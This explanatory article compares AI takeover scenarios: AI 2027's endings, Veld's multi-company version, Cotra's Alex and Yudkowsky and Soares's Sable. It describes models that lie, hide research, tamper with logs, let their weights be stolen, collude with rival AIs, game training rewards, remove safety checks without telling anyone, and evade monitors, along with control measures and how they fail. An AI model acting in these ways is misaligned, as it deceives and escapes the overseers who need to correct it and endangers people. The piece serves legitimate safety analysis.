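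Max Harms thought this turn reasonably likely. He wrote *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In it, he also predicted many alarms, all so ambiguous that people in power would learn to ignore them. He expected that models would sometimes act wildly misaligned and at other times be extremely cooperative, and that leaders would compare them to difficult employees and try to manage them better.

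In the race ending, Chinese safety researchers frighten the General Secretary with their case that AI is misaligned, and he offers large concessions in return for a pause. By then DeepCent is three months behind OpenBrain. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" and he agrees with them.

The AI Futures Project describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which humans have any plausible chance of control. In 2028 Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart, which is also misaligned, agree to support each other against the humans. The following year they persuade both countries to replace them with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which the public believes will serve both nations but which actually serves the two AIs. Consensus-1 then waits, because waiting makes success more certain and every week without treachery makes people trust it more. Eli Lifland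 told AXRP that the AIs in this story are in no hurry and want to be almost certain that they could survive on their own. In mid-2030, before anyone gets decisive evidence, Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

### How the slowdown ending gets its proof

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain doesn't shut Agent-4 down straight away either, because the people who want to go faster still have influence. Instead, it locks the shared memory that Agent-4's half a million copies use to pass their thoughts to one another. The copies now have to message each other in English on Slack, where weaker models can read everything.

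Agent-4 mostly behaves from then on, but it has to keep up its earlier lies. Its copies, no longer able to consult each other in private, invent new lies to protect the old ones. The alignment team uses these lies to train a lie detector. OpenBrain also brings in several dozen vetted outside researchers, which increases its alignment expertise fivefold and makes groupthink less likely.

The enlarged team takes frozen versions of Agent-4 from one week ago, two weeks ago and so on, isolates them, and asks each the same questions about its interpretability research. They all say the work is too complicated for humans, since this is the simplest lie and they can settle on it without communicating. But the questioners are interpretability experts, and when they press for details, the copies contradict one another.

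This works for the same reason that police question suspects separately. An honest copy only has to report what it remembers, while a lying copy has to guess what the others will make up. If five follow-up questions each had four believable false answers, two copies choosing at random would agree on all five about once in a thousand attempts. But copies of one model don't choose at random. They think alike and could easily arrive at the same lie, as they do with the first one. Using versions from different weeks should make them differ more, but the story depends on them differing enough, and nobody knows whether versions of a real model of this kind would.

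The team runs the lie detector over Agent-4's earlier statements and finds that the model has mostly solved mechanistic interpretability, in a form that humans could follow with effort. Agent-4 had hidden this so that it could align the next model to itself. In September, sceptics could blame a noisy probe's results on false alarms, but false alarms can't explain half a million copies concealing this research. OpenBrain finally shuts Agent-4 down and restarts Agent-3.

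In the slowdown ending, people establish within weeks of the vote that Agent-4 is misaligned, whereas in the race ending nobody ever does. So how long the detection window stays open depends partly on what overseers are willing to do while they are still unsure. In the slowdown ending, they have to cut Agent-4's copies off from each other, damaging a very productive system, before they have the evidence to justify it. They also have to arrange this without alerting Agent-4, which runs the company's cybersecurity.

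### What readable reasoning costs

With Agent-4 gone, OpenBrain has enough researchers to try dozens of approaches to alignment. It puts the most resources into faithful chain of thought. Each AI has to think in English, as the models of 2025 did, and OpenBrain doesn't train the thoughts to look nice. The first model built this way is Safer-1.

Safer-1, which OpenBrain trains in October, is less capable than Agent-4, the model the company had in September. Agent-4 could speed up AI research 70 times, while Safer-1 barely reaches 20 times. OpenBrain now makes 20 months' worth of algorithmic progress in a month, compared with the nearly six years' worth it would have made with Agent-4.

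Safer-1 is still misaligned. Its training is largely the same as Agent-4's and still rewards deception and the pursuit of power. But it can't plot anything substantial without writing the plot down, and people would read it. OpenBrain is therefore relying on control, meaning it can use the model safely even if the model's goals are bad. The readable thoughts also let researchers see in what ways Safer-1 is misaligned, which the company couldn't find out about any earlier model.

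OpenBrain can run a slower, more readable model and stay in the race only with the government's help. By December DeepCent has caught up. In the meantime the President has used the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government powers over private industry, to close the advanced AI projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 per cent, five times DeepCent's.

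### From Safer-1 to models that humans can't follow

Researchers use Safer-1 to learn which kinds of training produce the goals they want. They train it in one environment, read its chain of thought to see which parts of the spec it has adopted, then change the environment and try again. Before this, they could only compare the spec with the model's behaviour. *AI 2027* also lists techniques that might improve the training. *OpenBrain's alignment strategy from the Slowdown Ending*, a LessWrong post from late 2025, quotes one of them, which is to raise the share of computing power used for alignment training, for example from 1 per cent to 40 per cent.

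By January 2028 this work has produced Safer-2, which has roughly the same architecture as Safer-1 but is trained to have the right goals rather than just appear to have them. Safer-2 is aligned, and humans can read its reasoning. AIs do most of the thinking and all of the coding needed to develop it, because hundreds of the best human researchers would need many years to do it alone. The humans read and debate the experiment reports because they don't fully trust the AIs.

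Safer-3 has a more advanced architecture, similar to Agent-4's. Humans can no longer follow the model's reasoning, but Safer-2 can. The plan is for Safer-2 to check Safer-3, for Safer-3 to check the next model, and so on. By February, Safer-3 speeds up research 200 times, compared with 150 times for DeepCent's model, so OpenBrain has more than recovered the speed it gave up.

OpenBrain had also relied on one model to check the next when Agent-3 was monitoring Agent-4. The main difference now is that the first supervisor, Safer-2, starts out aligned and people have read its reasoning, whereas Agent-3 was already misaligned when it began supervising and nobody could read its thoughts to find out. But if people have misjudged Safer-2, or if Safer-2 misjudges Safer-3, all the later models will build on the error.

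The superintelligent Safer-4 arrives in April 2028, and by then the alignment team can't keep up. The arguments for its safety seem sound and the tests look good, but AIs wrote most of both. If Safer-4 is misaligned, the team will have no way of knowing until it is too late. Some staff beg for more time but don't get it because DeepCent is so close behind. In the story, Safer-4 turns out to be aligned.

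| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Committee's vote | 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 | 6–4 to slow down |
| What happens to Agent-4 | It designs Agent-5 to serve it | OpenBrain shuts it down |
| Next model | Agent-5, November 2027 | Safer-1, weaker than Agent-4 |
| Reasoning humans can read | None | Safer-1's and Safer-2's |
| Lead over DeepCent | Grows to three months | Gone by December, then slowly regained |
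| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 |
| Is it aligned? | No | Yes, though nobody can be sure at the time |

The table shows a total delay of about four months. That is short in calendar time, and most of the slowdown ending is still a very fast race.

In the slowdown ending, China goes through something close to the race ending. Its leaders know what happened with Agent-4 and suspect that their own model has the same fault, but they can't slow down without falling further behind. They choose an alignment method that promises quick results with little loss of performance. In June 2028 American diplomats tell them that their newest model, DeepCent-2, is probably misaligned, and offer a set of tests. The Chinese have older models run the tests, and DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans ask whether DeepCent-2 could have sabotaged the tests, and how long it has been in charge of security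 at the data centres. The conversation resolves nothing. DeepCent-2 later admits to Safer-4, in a way it could deny, that it doesn't care about China at all. The two AIs make a private deal, and China's leaders don't learn the truth until 2030, when DeepCent-2 helps to bring down their government.

### How much luck the good ending needs

Harms wrote that he did not take the slowdown path very seriously, and that the race looked far more true to him. His first objection is that a model as clever as Agent-4 would have read *AI 2027*, would see that the committee might shut it down, and would prepare. He expects it to escape from its data centres as a precaution and to set up dead man's switches, arrangements that trigger automatically if someone turns it off. The AI Futures Project had asked why Agent-4 would bother to escape while its position inside the company was improving, and Harms replied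 that the slowdown ending is the reason. The project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) departs from the earlier story on two main points, one of which is the shutdown.

He also doubted that leaders would take misalignment so seriously. In his experience, how much the idea worries people depends mostly on what they believed before seeing any evidence. Presidents are used to leading humans, so they would ask for better oversight of Agent-4 before considering building a different kind of mind. He didn't hold this view firmly, because leaders with an engineering background might persuade presidents otherwise.

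Harms also thought the story was too optimistic about cooperation. If one country stopped and went back to a weaker model, he expected the other to overtake it. If both paused, he expected people who wanted faster progress to take the models abroad and start again. He thought that only a worldwide moratorium was likely to work and that it would be extremely hard to get. He also suspected that the calm American election of 2028 was wishful thinking.

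Harms's objection to the Safer models is technical, and it would matter even if Agent-4 did not resist and governments cooperated. He approves of keeping the reasoning in English, not training it directly, and adding paraphrasers, which are programs that reword a model's thoughts so that a hidden code would not survive. But OpenBrain then tries many kinds of training and keeps whichever ones produce a model whose thoughts look safe. Harms counts this as what he calls "The Most Forbidden Technique", because selecting hard for models that seem safe also selects for models that are good at seeming safe.

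Suppose, for illustration, that OpenBrain tries 200 training methods, of which 5 produce aligned models. Of the other 195, one in ten produces a misaligned model whose written thoughts show no sign of misalignment. About 25 methods will then pass inspection, and a team that picks one of them has a 20 per cent chance of picking a good one. If the rate were one in a thousand instead of one in ten, the chance would be about 96 per cent. So the plan depends on how often a misaligned model can think in English without revealing its misalignment, and *AI 2027* assumes that this is very rare.

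The LessWrong post about OpenBrain's strategy raised a different problem. The slowdown ending needs a model that can do superhuman AI research and whose reasoning humans can read. If models that reason in text can't reach that level, OpenBrain would have to invent another readable architecture that can before building Safer-1, and no one knows what that would be. The post predicted that text-based models wouldn't even become superhuman coders. AI progress since 2025 has made the test results behind that prediction out of date, but the slowdown ending still needs one model that is both readable and capable enough.

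The AI Futures Project concedes much of this. It says that the ending makes optimistic technical assumptions about alignment and describes people muddling through with the help of luck, rude awakenings and decent people winning power struggles. In the AXRP interview, Lifland agreed that humanity gets luckier in this ending than it should. He said his team had tried for a while to write a good ending that didn't depend on solving alignment during a pause of two or three months, but had trouble making one seem realistic because they couldn't find believable geopolitics that would allow a much longer pause.

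The AI Futures Project says that the slowdown ending is a forecast and "not a recommendation". It considers slowing down the better of the committee's two choices, but doesn't think anyone should aim for the plan that follows. It believes that Anthropic and OpenAI are aiming for something like that plan. The project instead recommends the slower path in *AI 2040*. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote both works, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that companies should spread the development over something like ten years instead of rushing through it in one. The project doesn't think this is likely. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, the writers give such a plan a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening, and Kokotajlo thinks that even then there would be roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe.

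## A 2026 scenario with several competing companies

The slowdown ending of AI 2027 works only because Agent-4 lets OpenBrain switch it off. Daniel Kokotajlo now considers this a flaw. He admitted that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies", and said that a real model of this kind would probably find some way to resist. He was commenting on *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later scenario that the AI Futures Project published in January 2026. Steven Veld wrote it while at ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, a research training programme, and Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland helped him choose the events. Veld thinks these events are the most likely, and the other two agree that they are at least plausible.

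Veld made two main changes to the AI Futures Project's scenario and tried to work out what would follow. Agent-4 now prepares for being caught, and OpenBrain has two strong American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, which start 2027 only a month behind it. In the original, OpenBrain's rivals were three to nine months behind, and by July 2027 they were only approaching what OpenBrain had in January.

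Veld kept the 2027 dates to avoid changing too much at once, but made some smaller changes. In his scenario, alignment is slightly easier, the US government reacts somewhat more competently, and the AIs' powers of persuasion matter more. If things go better than in AI 2027, the easier alignment and more competent government may explain the improvement as much as competition does.

### Three companies, two kinds of reasoning

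Early in 2027, OpenBrain adds neuralese to Agent-2's written chain of thought and calls the result Agent-3. NeuroMorph soon does the same with Neuro-2. Elaris also tries neuralese but finds that it makes reward hacking harder to catch. Elaris wants to protect its reputation for reliable personal assistants, so it keeps its model's reasoning in readable text for now, makes that reasoning more efficient, and releases Elara-2.

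| | OpenBrain | NeuroMorph | Elaris Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model in April 2027 | Agent-3 | Neuro-2 | Elara-2 |
| Reasoning | Neuralese added | Neuralese added | Readable text |
| Alignment, according to Veld | Misaligned, but mostly follows instructions | Misaligned, but mostly follows instructions | Mostly aligned |
| Share of computing power spent on safety by August | 3% | 9%, up from 4% | 7% |
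| Next model | Agent-4 | Neuro-3 | Elara-3, with neuralese |
| What the company can't rule out | That Agent-4 is scheming | That Neuro-3 hides its reward hacking better | That Elara-3 hides faults that earlier neuralese models showed |

### The hospital deaths

In May and June, executives argue about whether to sell their newest models or save the computing power for research. They need revenue and investment to keep expanding, and the first company to reach the market gains most, so they sell. A hospital network then asks Neuro-2 to update a software library in its medication-dispensing system. Neuro-2 removes a safety check that rarely triggers, to make the code respond faster. Under heavy load, the system lets extra doses through, and four intensive-care patients die.

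NeuroMorph's researchers find in the model's logs and reasoning traces that Neuro-2 knew an overdose was possible, went ahead anyway, and didn't tell the engineers. They can probably see this because NeuroMorph added neuralese to the written reasoning without replacing it, though Veld doesn't say so. He explains that training had rewarded the model for speed, and that it had never encountered the exact conditions that caused the overdose, so nobody had trained this kind of reward hacking out of it.

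The evidence against Neuro-2 is decisive because the model knew the risk and kept quiet, and its maker has no innocent explanation for that. But the evidence shows that Neuro-2 was careless about anything training didn't reward, not that it was plotting against NeuroMorph. It is weak evidence about whether a more capable model at another company is scheming.

NeuroMorph takes Neuro-2 off the market, and the White House places more federal staff at all three companies. Congress passes a long-debated bill that requires companies to give the Department of Energy their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained network) for national security tests and provides $1.5 billion for research on interpretability and control.

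Competition makes this warning possible because the companies in Veld's story need customers. They release a powerful model, and it fails in a hospital, where outsiders can see the result. In AI 2027, by contrast, OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 and Agent-3 to itself and sells only a smaller version of Agent-3. Veld thinks releasing models sooner probably reduces the danger overall because it makes people aware of what the models can do.

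Some readers doubted that four deaths would have this effect. One, commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog, guessed that an AI would have to kill about 10,000 people by accident before the public mood shifted. This reader also expected people to demand an end to AI rather than better alignment, and thought most users couldn't tell Agent-3 from Agent-4 in an ordinary conversation. Veld answered that the deaths come on top of mass unemployment, and that the executive branch, which hears directly from defence and intelligence officials, takes the strongest measures in the story. He also saw a substantial chance that the government's response would be inadequate or misguided.

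### The drop in reward hacking

Before the deaths, NeuroMorph had been seeing less reward hacking. Its safety team now finds that much of this drop came from the behaviour becoming harder to catch. OpenBrain had the same problem in AI 2027, where it couldn't tell whether Agent-3 was lying less or had become better at hiding its lies.

Veld doesn't explain how NeuroMorph finds out, but failures like the one at the hospital suggest a way. They come to light through the harm they do, independently of the company's monitors, so the company can check how many of them the monitors had flagged. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that monitors once caught 15 of every 20 failures that customers later reported, and now catch only 5. If the monitors' total has fallen from 300 cases to 100, the true number is still 400, because 300 is 75 per cent of 400 and 100 is 25 per cent of it. The method works only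 for failures that customers eventually notice, so it would miss a model that hid its failures from everyone.

NeuroMorph raises the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 4 to 9 per cent. It gets particularly good results from deception probes, which use little enough computing power to run while the model works. After another round of alignment training, it names the new model Neuro-3.

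The training seems to have worked, but NeuroMorph has just learned that a model can appear to improve when it is only misbehaving more subtly, and the company can't rule out that this has happened again. Real models have done this when developers penalised visible cheating. NeuroMorph starts using Neuro-3 internally anyway because OpenBrain is pulling further ahead. While Neuro-3 is used only internally, no customers will find the failures that the company's monitors miss.

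The public disaster leads NeuroMorph to more than double its safety effort, but the company still doesn't know whether its next model is safe. It could have held Neuro-3 back until it had better evidence, but with rivals this close, it might have lost its place in the race.

### How Elaris gives up readable reasoning

Elaris has more computing power than OpenBrain but is falling behind because its models still reason in text. In July and August it uses NeuroMorph's latest interpretability research to train a neuralese model that doesn't show the misbehaviour Elaris had seen in earlier attempts. Satisfied, the company names the model Elara-3 and puts it to work on its research, which speeds up at once.

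Elaris keeps its reasoning readable for only about four months. It cares about reliability, has seen firsthand how neuralese weakens oversight, and devotes more than twice as large a share of its computing power to safety as OpenBrain does, but it still gives up readable reasoning once its rivals are faster. In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, government help lets OpenBrain return to readable reasoning, but no company does so in Veld's story.

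The switch is harmless because Elara-3 is aligned, though Elaris can't be sure of this at the time. According to Veld, it is aligned because honesty tends to carry over from one model to the next. Elara-2's honesty training had worked, so the model tells its developers the truth about its behaviour. They notice when its alignment starts to drift and correct it before the next model. Veld calls this process brittle, because other goals can outweigh or distort a model's honesty during training.

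Veld says that Elaris succeeds partly because he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the AI Futures Project. Having more companies also improves the chance that at least one builds an aligned model, but it raises the chance that at least one builds a misaligned model too. If each company had a 30 per cent chance of building an aligned model, independently of the others, three companies would have a 66 per cent chance of producing at least one aligned model and a 97 per cent chance of producing at least one misaligned model. Real companies share methods and face similar pressures, so they would be more likely than independent ones to succeed or fail together. Veld isn't sure whether the greater variety of models makes a good outcome more or less likely.

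### How Agent-4 prepares

Agent-4 appears at OpenBrain in September, with hidden goals and anomalies much like those in AI 2027. In Veld's version, it is also extremely good at prediction. It sees a significant chance that OpenBrain will catch it and shut it down or retrain it, so it looks for a way to avoid this.

Agent-4 could copy its weights to outside computers, but it would have little computing power there, no alibi if someone noticed, and no powerful ally, so it prefers to let itself be stolen. Chinese hackers often try to take OpenBrain's weights. Agent-4 handles much of the company's cybersecurity, so it lets their next attempt succeed and hides the evidence. Neither OpenBrain nor the hackers realise that Agent-4 helped.

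The copy reaches DeepCent, whose model Deep-1 comes from the stolen Agent-2 and is also misaligned. By now Deep-1 practically runs the company, and the staff let it study Agent-4 almost freely. It evades DeepCent's monitoring and talks to Agent-4 in secret, and the two agree to work together. Deep-1 takes the risk because it expects the better-equipped Americans to overtake it otherwise. All this happens in early October, so when officials in Washington decide what to do about Agent-4 weeks later, shutting it down at OpenBrain can no longer remove it.

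### Rival models test each other

On 10 October a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo. OpenBrain locks Agent-4's shared memory, as it does in the slowdown ending. NeuroMorph and Elaris merge, with Elara-3 as their main model. Some people dismiss the memo as science fiction. The President wants more evidence, so he orders Agent-4 and Elara-3 to test each other's alignment. Nobody has evidence as serious against Elara-3, but it would be bad practice to rely on its tests of Agent-4 without testing it too.

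The Department of Energy collects both models' memories and logs, and sets up several copies of each, isolated from one another so that they can't collude. In a week, the two AIs run hundreds of tests that would have taken human researchers months to devise. They decode each other's neuralese memories and search them for signs of misbehaviour, give each other real tasks and watch for sabotage, and use interpretability tools to look for deliberate deception.

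OpenAI and Anthropic have tried something milder: they agreed to check the alignment of each other's publicly available models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. Anthropic looked for sycophancy, whistleblowing, self-preservation and willingness to help people misuse the models. In Veld's version, the models are secret and humans can no longer examine them well themselves.

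Elara-3 correctly becomes more and more confident that Agent-4 is adversarially misaligned. But Agent-4 has already removed the most incriminating evidence from its logs, including any sign that it helped the thieves. It also points to Elara-3's most suspicious actions and thoughts to make the accusation less believable. Human experts can't follow most of the testing, so they have to weigh one AI's case against the other's.

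Officials can't tell from mutual accusations alone which model is misaligned, because an honest examiner accuses a misaligned model, but a misaligned examiner may accuse any model. Suppose officials start with independent suspicions of 50 per cent for Agent-4 and 20 per cent for Elara-3. If honest examiners never make false accusations, two accusations rule out only the possibility that both models are aligned. The suspicion of Agent-4 rises to 83 per cent and that of Elara-3 to 33 per cent. Agent-4 remains the main suspect only because officials suspected it more at the start.

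Veld thinks the aligned model still has an advantage in such a contest, because "reality has no holes in it, but false stories do". The slowdown ending uses the same idea when isolated copies of Agent-4 contradict one another. This advantage helps only if the judges can find the inconsistencies, and Agent-4 is the more capable model and had time to tamper with the records.

### Why the government acts without proof

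The experts' report concludes that if either model is adversarially misaligned, it could probably protect its goals from further alignment training. Retraining Agent-4, as in the race ending, would therefore not prove that it was aligned. For any chance at an aligned model, developers would have to shut down the suspect model and train a new one by different methods.

The White House worries about losing the race to China, but it also sees that if America wins with a misaligned AI, the AI is the real winner. It decides that it can't keep running a model that is "more likely than not to be misaligned", so the President orders OpenBrain to shut down every copy of Agent-4. Elaris may keep running Elara-3 under very strict controls while the tests continue.

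In this scenario the government acts on a probability, whereas in the slowdown ending OpenBrain waits for proof before it shuts Agent-4 down. Competition makes acting without proof easier because America now has another advanced model to fall back on. When OpenBrain was far ahead, giving up Agent-4 meant going back to a much weaker model. The hospital deaths have also prepared the public and officials to take the memo seriously.

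In China, the same test results persuade hardly anyone. Chinese experts use Deep-1 to help interpret the results, and it steers them towards doubt. Most remain unsure but suspect that America shut Agent-4 down because it wouldn't serve American ambitions. DeepCent freezes its copies of Agent-4 as a precaution but keeps the weights. Before the freeze is complete, Agent-4 copies itself to cryptocurrency-mining farms and small cloud providers around the world.

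### Who controls the outcome

In November the President has most of OpenBrain's computing power sold to Elaris, which devotes 20 per cent of its total to alignment and control. Agent-4 publishes its own weights online and offers its services to dozens of governments. It tells them that America shut it down for refusing to be a tool of American power, and that they can switch it off whenever they like. America offers other countries access to Elara-3 if they let inspectors into their data centres. More than a dozen, including Russia, India and Brazil, refuse and start using Agent-4.

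Agent-4 helps criminal groups, and some governments then hire it to fight crime. It gains control of weapons in some countries and hides back doors in military software in others. An aligned model would have to ask permission for such steps, and Veld considers not having to ask one of the main advantages of misaligned models.

In December an Iranian drone swarm hits an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China threaten nuclear war unless America stops its AI development. Agent-4 and Deep-2, the successor to Deep-1, put their chance of taking over the world at only 10 per cent and expect Elara-3 to overtake them soon. They secretly offer it a deal in which Deep-2 would get half of space, Agent-4 a quarter, and Elara-3 the remaining quarter on behalf of America and its allies. Elara-3 would also get Earth.

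Elara-3 reports the whole conversation to the White House, which sees no better option than the private deal. Other governments hear only about an arms control treaty, under which the world shuts down about 90 per cent of its AI computing power for a few months. The three AIs design a new one, Consensus-1, to enforce both the treaty and the deal. It eventually runs on most of the world's AI chips. In the following decades, America leads a world government, and China's leaders learn that Deep-2 betrayed them. Humans permanently lose three-quarters of space.

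Kokotajlo found this sequence a bit too fast and too optimistic, though he said similar things happen quite often in the project's tabletop exercises. He thought America might have kept racing and won, or a world war might have followed. Veld considers it plausible that the treaty would collapse and the AIs would attack, but he chose the version in which the treaty holds, largely because it was easier to work out.

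In Veld's ending, the AIs settle the terms and humans ratify them. American leaders know what they are agreeing to because Elara-3 tells them, but two months earlier their own experts couldn't establish that Elara-3 was aligned. If the leaders had been wrong to trust it, no human would have been able to notice. Even the three AIs are only fairly certain that Consensus-1 will honour their deal, because they also find alignment difficult.

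## Two stories of a single model that learns concealment: Alex and Sable

In the stories so far, companies build a series of models, and the later ones hide more than the earlier ones. Developers therefore have a record of past failures and some older models to compare with the new one. In two other well-known stories, a single model goes through the whole change. A model called Alex learns during training what people can and can't catch, while one called Sable outgrows its safeguards in one night.

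Alex is the model in Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022). Cotra, who worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, used Alex's story to explain why correcting a model's deceptions might teach it to deceive more carefully.

### What Magma does

Cotra imagines an AI company, Magma, that trains Alex to do any research job a scientist could do at a computer. She argues that AI is more likely than not to take over if three assumptions hold:

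- Magma races forward, and doesn't stop before its models become powerful enough to defeat humanity.
- Its training method keeps working on larger models and harder tasks, until Alex can advance science and technology by itself.
- Its safety effort is naive. Magma works hard to make Alex behave well from day to day, but takes only the most obvious steps against a takeover.

Cotra adopted the racing and naive-safety assumptions, which she didn't necessarily believe, to see what would happen if nobody took special precautions, so that people could then discuss which precautions were worth taking. She also expected real development to be slower and messier, with companies training models for years on what they learn from use. So her argument is conditional, and Magma's rapid progress isn't her estimate of how long people will have.

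Alex goes through much the same training stages as a real model, but on harder and more varied tasks. Some rewards are automatic, such as the score in a game, but many come from human raters, who judge whether an answer seems truthful, code is well written or a business plan sounds promising.

Whenever Magma's researchers catch Alex deceiving someone, they add similar situations to the training data and penalise deception there. They then test Alex on situations they had held back to see whether the problem returns. Cotra expects that eventually no test Magma can devise will show Alex lying, breaking the law or doing harm. Magma therefore loses the ability to detect Alex's misalignment while Alex is still in the laboratory, and interprets the test results as good news.

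### Why an honest model scores lower

The argument starts from the fact that raters make mistakes, some of them predictable. Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would get more reward for hiding this than for saying it. She expects Magma's staff to have blind spots too. People also like quick fixes, neglect rare disasters and overlook harms spread thinly over many victims, so Alex can sometimes raise its score by doing damage that the raters underestimate.

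A model can exploit these mistakes deliberately only if it understands its situation. Cotra thought GPT-3, a leading language model at the time, had little of this understanding. It could say that OpenAI had trained it but couldn't use that fact consistently. She expected Alex to understand its raters at least as well as a literature student understands how a professor's politics affect grades. Alex could learn this from its work, which includes machine learning research, and from its training, much of which consists of people's reactions. Hiding all these clues from Alex would make it far less useful.

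A model that knows what raters reward can earn higher ratings than an honest one. Cotra calls this "playing the training game", a phrase AI 2027 later applied to Agent-3.

Suppose, as an invented example, that raters judge 980 of 1,000 tasks correctly and prefer a flattering or false answer on the other 20. An honest model earns full reward on 980 tasks, while a model that plays the training game earns it on all 1,000. The two behave identically on the 980 tasks. Better raters might cut the 20 mistakes to 2, but the honest model would still earn less. Cotra points out that even if Magma removed every such case, the two strategies would only earn equal reward, so the rewards would still not favour honesty.

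She didn't think this did much direct harm in the laboratory. Students and advertisers shade the truth all the time. She worried about what the same strategy would do later, when Magma connects huge numbers of copies to the internet and sets them to work on chips, software and their own improvement. Magma's researchers would soon be like someone from 1700 trying to follow a sped-up film of everything that happened between then and 2022. They could still reward the copies for crude results such as rising profits, but they couldn't judge individual decisions.

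At some point the copies could seize the computers that record their rewards, or show people fake records of what is happening in the data centre. An Alex that wants reward would have reason to do this, and so would an Alex that wants something else, because people could then no longer retrain it. Cotra accepts that Alex might instead have come to want to help people, but its laboratory record would look the same. A helpful Alex would also have had to mislead its raters, or training would have pushed it towards goals that allowed it to. She doesn't count the takeover as a failure to generalise, since Alex is applying what it learned to new circumstances. Larger models usually generalise better, so they would make the problem worse.

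### What a penalty for deception teaches

Alex could misjudge its chances and get caught bypassing Magma's security, which would give the company a clear warning. Under the naive-safety assumption, Magma penalises this heavily, looks for similar incidents in the records, penalises those too, and sets traps to see whether Alex will try again. Cotra expects researchers to catch far fewer incidents after this.

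Alex could learn from this not to deceive people, or only not to deceive them when they might find out. Magma can test which lesson it learned only if Alex mistakes a test for a moment when nobody is watching. Cotra notes in an appendix that lowering past rewards retroactively doesn't solve the problem, because Alex can aim for whatever reward remains after all the corrections. A successful coup would be the one deception that nobody could penalise afterwards. She concludes that punishing failed attempts would probably select for patience.

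Penalties can still restrain a model that cares only about getting caught. Suppose Alex gains 1 point from a successful deception and loses 20 from a detected one. If the chance of detection is q, deception raises Alex's expected score only when 1 − q is greater than 20q, which means q must be below about 4.8 per cent. Alex will therefore pass up many chances that would have worked. Cotra agrees that traps would probably deter some fraud, theft and hacking, because Alex can't always tell a trap from a real opportunity.

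But the same penalties also train Alex to estimate q accurately, and it gets better at this as it learns things that people don't know. Cotra's example is a security flaw that Alex can recognise only because of its own discoveries about computer hardware. Magma's engineers couldn't have planted a flaw they don't understand, so Alex can be fairly sure that it isn't a trap. She also repeats alignment researcher Paul Christiano's suggestion that a model could wait until someone factors an extremely large number, which would take too much computing power to do just for a test but will probably happen eventually.

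The argument does not establish that training would produce such a model. Cotra says Alex has an incentive to play the training game, meaning that this behaviour would earn more reward, and she treats whether training finds it as a separate question. A model can't be rewarded for a deception it never tries. But a single success would make the next attempt more likely, and a model that Magma trains to find creative solutions will probably try many things. Researchers have since seen real models hide their cheating after developers penalised visible cheating, so training can at least teach models to conceal it, though experiments are needed to show how often they learn this instead of honesty.

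### What might favour honesty

Cotra considers three reasons to hope that training would favour an honest model anyway, and finds none of them convincing.

Honesty might be simpler, because a liar has to keep track of both what it believes and what it has told people. She thinks this could matter if the two strategies earned nearly the same reward, but she expects honesty to earn Alex considerably less. Undercover agents also find lying hard, but they do it because their lives depend on it.

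Early lessons may also last. Adults catch small children stealing, and most of the children grow up unwilling to steal even when they could get away with it. Magma might likewise catch a young, clumsy Alex often enough to give it a lasting dislike of tricks. Cotra replies that Alex could just as well acquire a lasting taste for novelty or speed, since these also help it early on. Alex also differs from a small child because it has already read a great deal about how people train AI when reinforcement learning begins. Kokotajlo suspects that a model's goals change much more in the first tenth of reinforcement learning than in the rest. If so, Cotra's reply is weaker, and early honesty training has a better chance of lasting.

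Some researchers also point out that neural networks have repeatedly performed better than theory predicted. Cotra accepts this, but says they have been surprisingly good specifically at earning high reward. This is not reassuring if the behavior that earns high reward is not always honest.

She also doubts that several simple improvements to the feedback would be enough. Magma could have well-informed people grade how Alex treats badly informed ones, and then have better-informed people grade it again, but Alex could work out who the best available judges are and try to please them. Asking for proof works in mathematics but much less well in economics or policy, where people often find bad arguments persuasive. More varied raters would cancel out some biases, but flattery works on almost everyone, and constant variety would give Alex more practice at working out what each situation rewards.

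She thinks measures that don't take good behaviour at face value might help more. Developers could reward Alex for following honest procedures even when the result is poor, so that it gains nothing by lying to improve the result. They could learn to read its motives from its internal workings, or train different kinds of models to expose one another's plans. Magma could also use only models too weak to take over and ask them for help with alignment. None of this was ready in 2022, and much of it depends on people being able to understand what the model knows.

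Cotra also described evidence that would change her mind. Researchers would first show that a model has some ability, such as recognising the colour red. They would then design training that rewards the model for using that ability, for example by approaching red objects. Before running the training, they would correctly predict that the model will do some other particular thing instead, such as approach purple objects. If they could do this many times in different areas, she would be more willing to believe that they could also predict when a model will stay honest even when honesty is against its interests. She expected even optimists to find this test hard to meet.

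Weaker evidence, such as a falling count of faults, would probably not settle the matter. Cotra thought the two sides could draw opposite conclusions from the same observations for years. By the time anyone had uncontroversial evidence, a takeover attempt might be only months away or might already have happened.

### Sable's sixteen hours

Sable appears in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a September 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and they tell Sable's story to show one way this could happen.

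A company called Galvanic builds Sable to reason mostly in vectors, which AI 2027 calls neuralese. Galvanic is not too worried, because other AIs can translate a little of the reasoning back into words. One night Galvanic has Sable think for sixteen hours, using a new technique that runs much more of its thinking in parallel.

During the night Sable thinks so much about how to think that it develops new concepts. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the change to the difference between folk theory and science. They write that an alarm that fires at thoughts of gods throwing lightning bolts might work in both English and Spanish, but it will miss someone who has started to think about electricity and air pressure. Readers quoted this passage in the discussion under *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to one of the book's reviewers. As a real precedent, the book notes that companies trained chatbots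 in English to refuse requests for drug recipes, but as late as 2024 people could get round this by asking in Portuguese.

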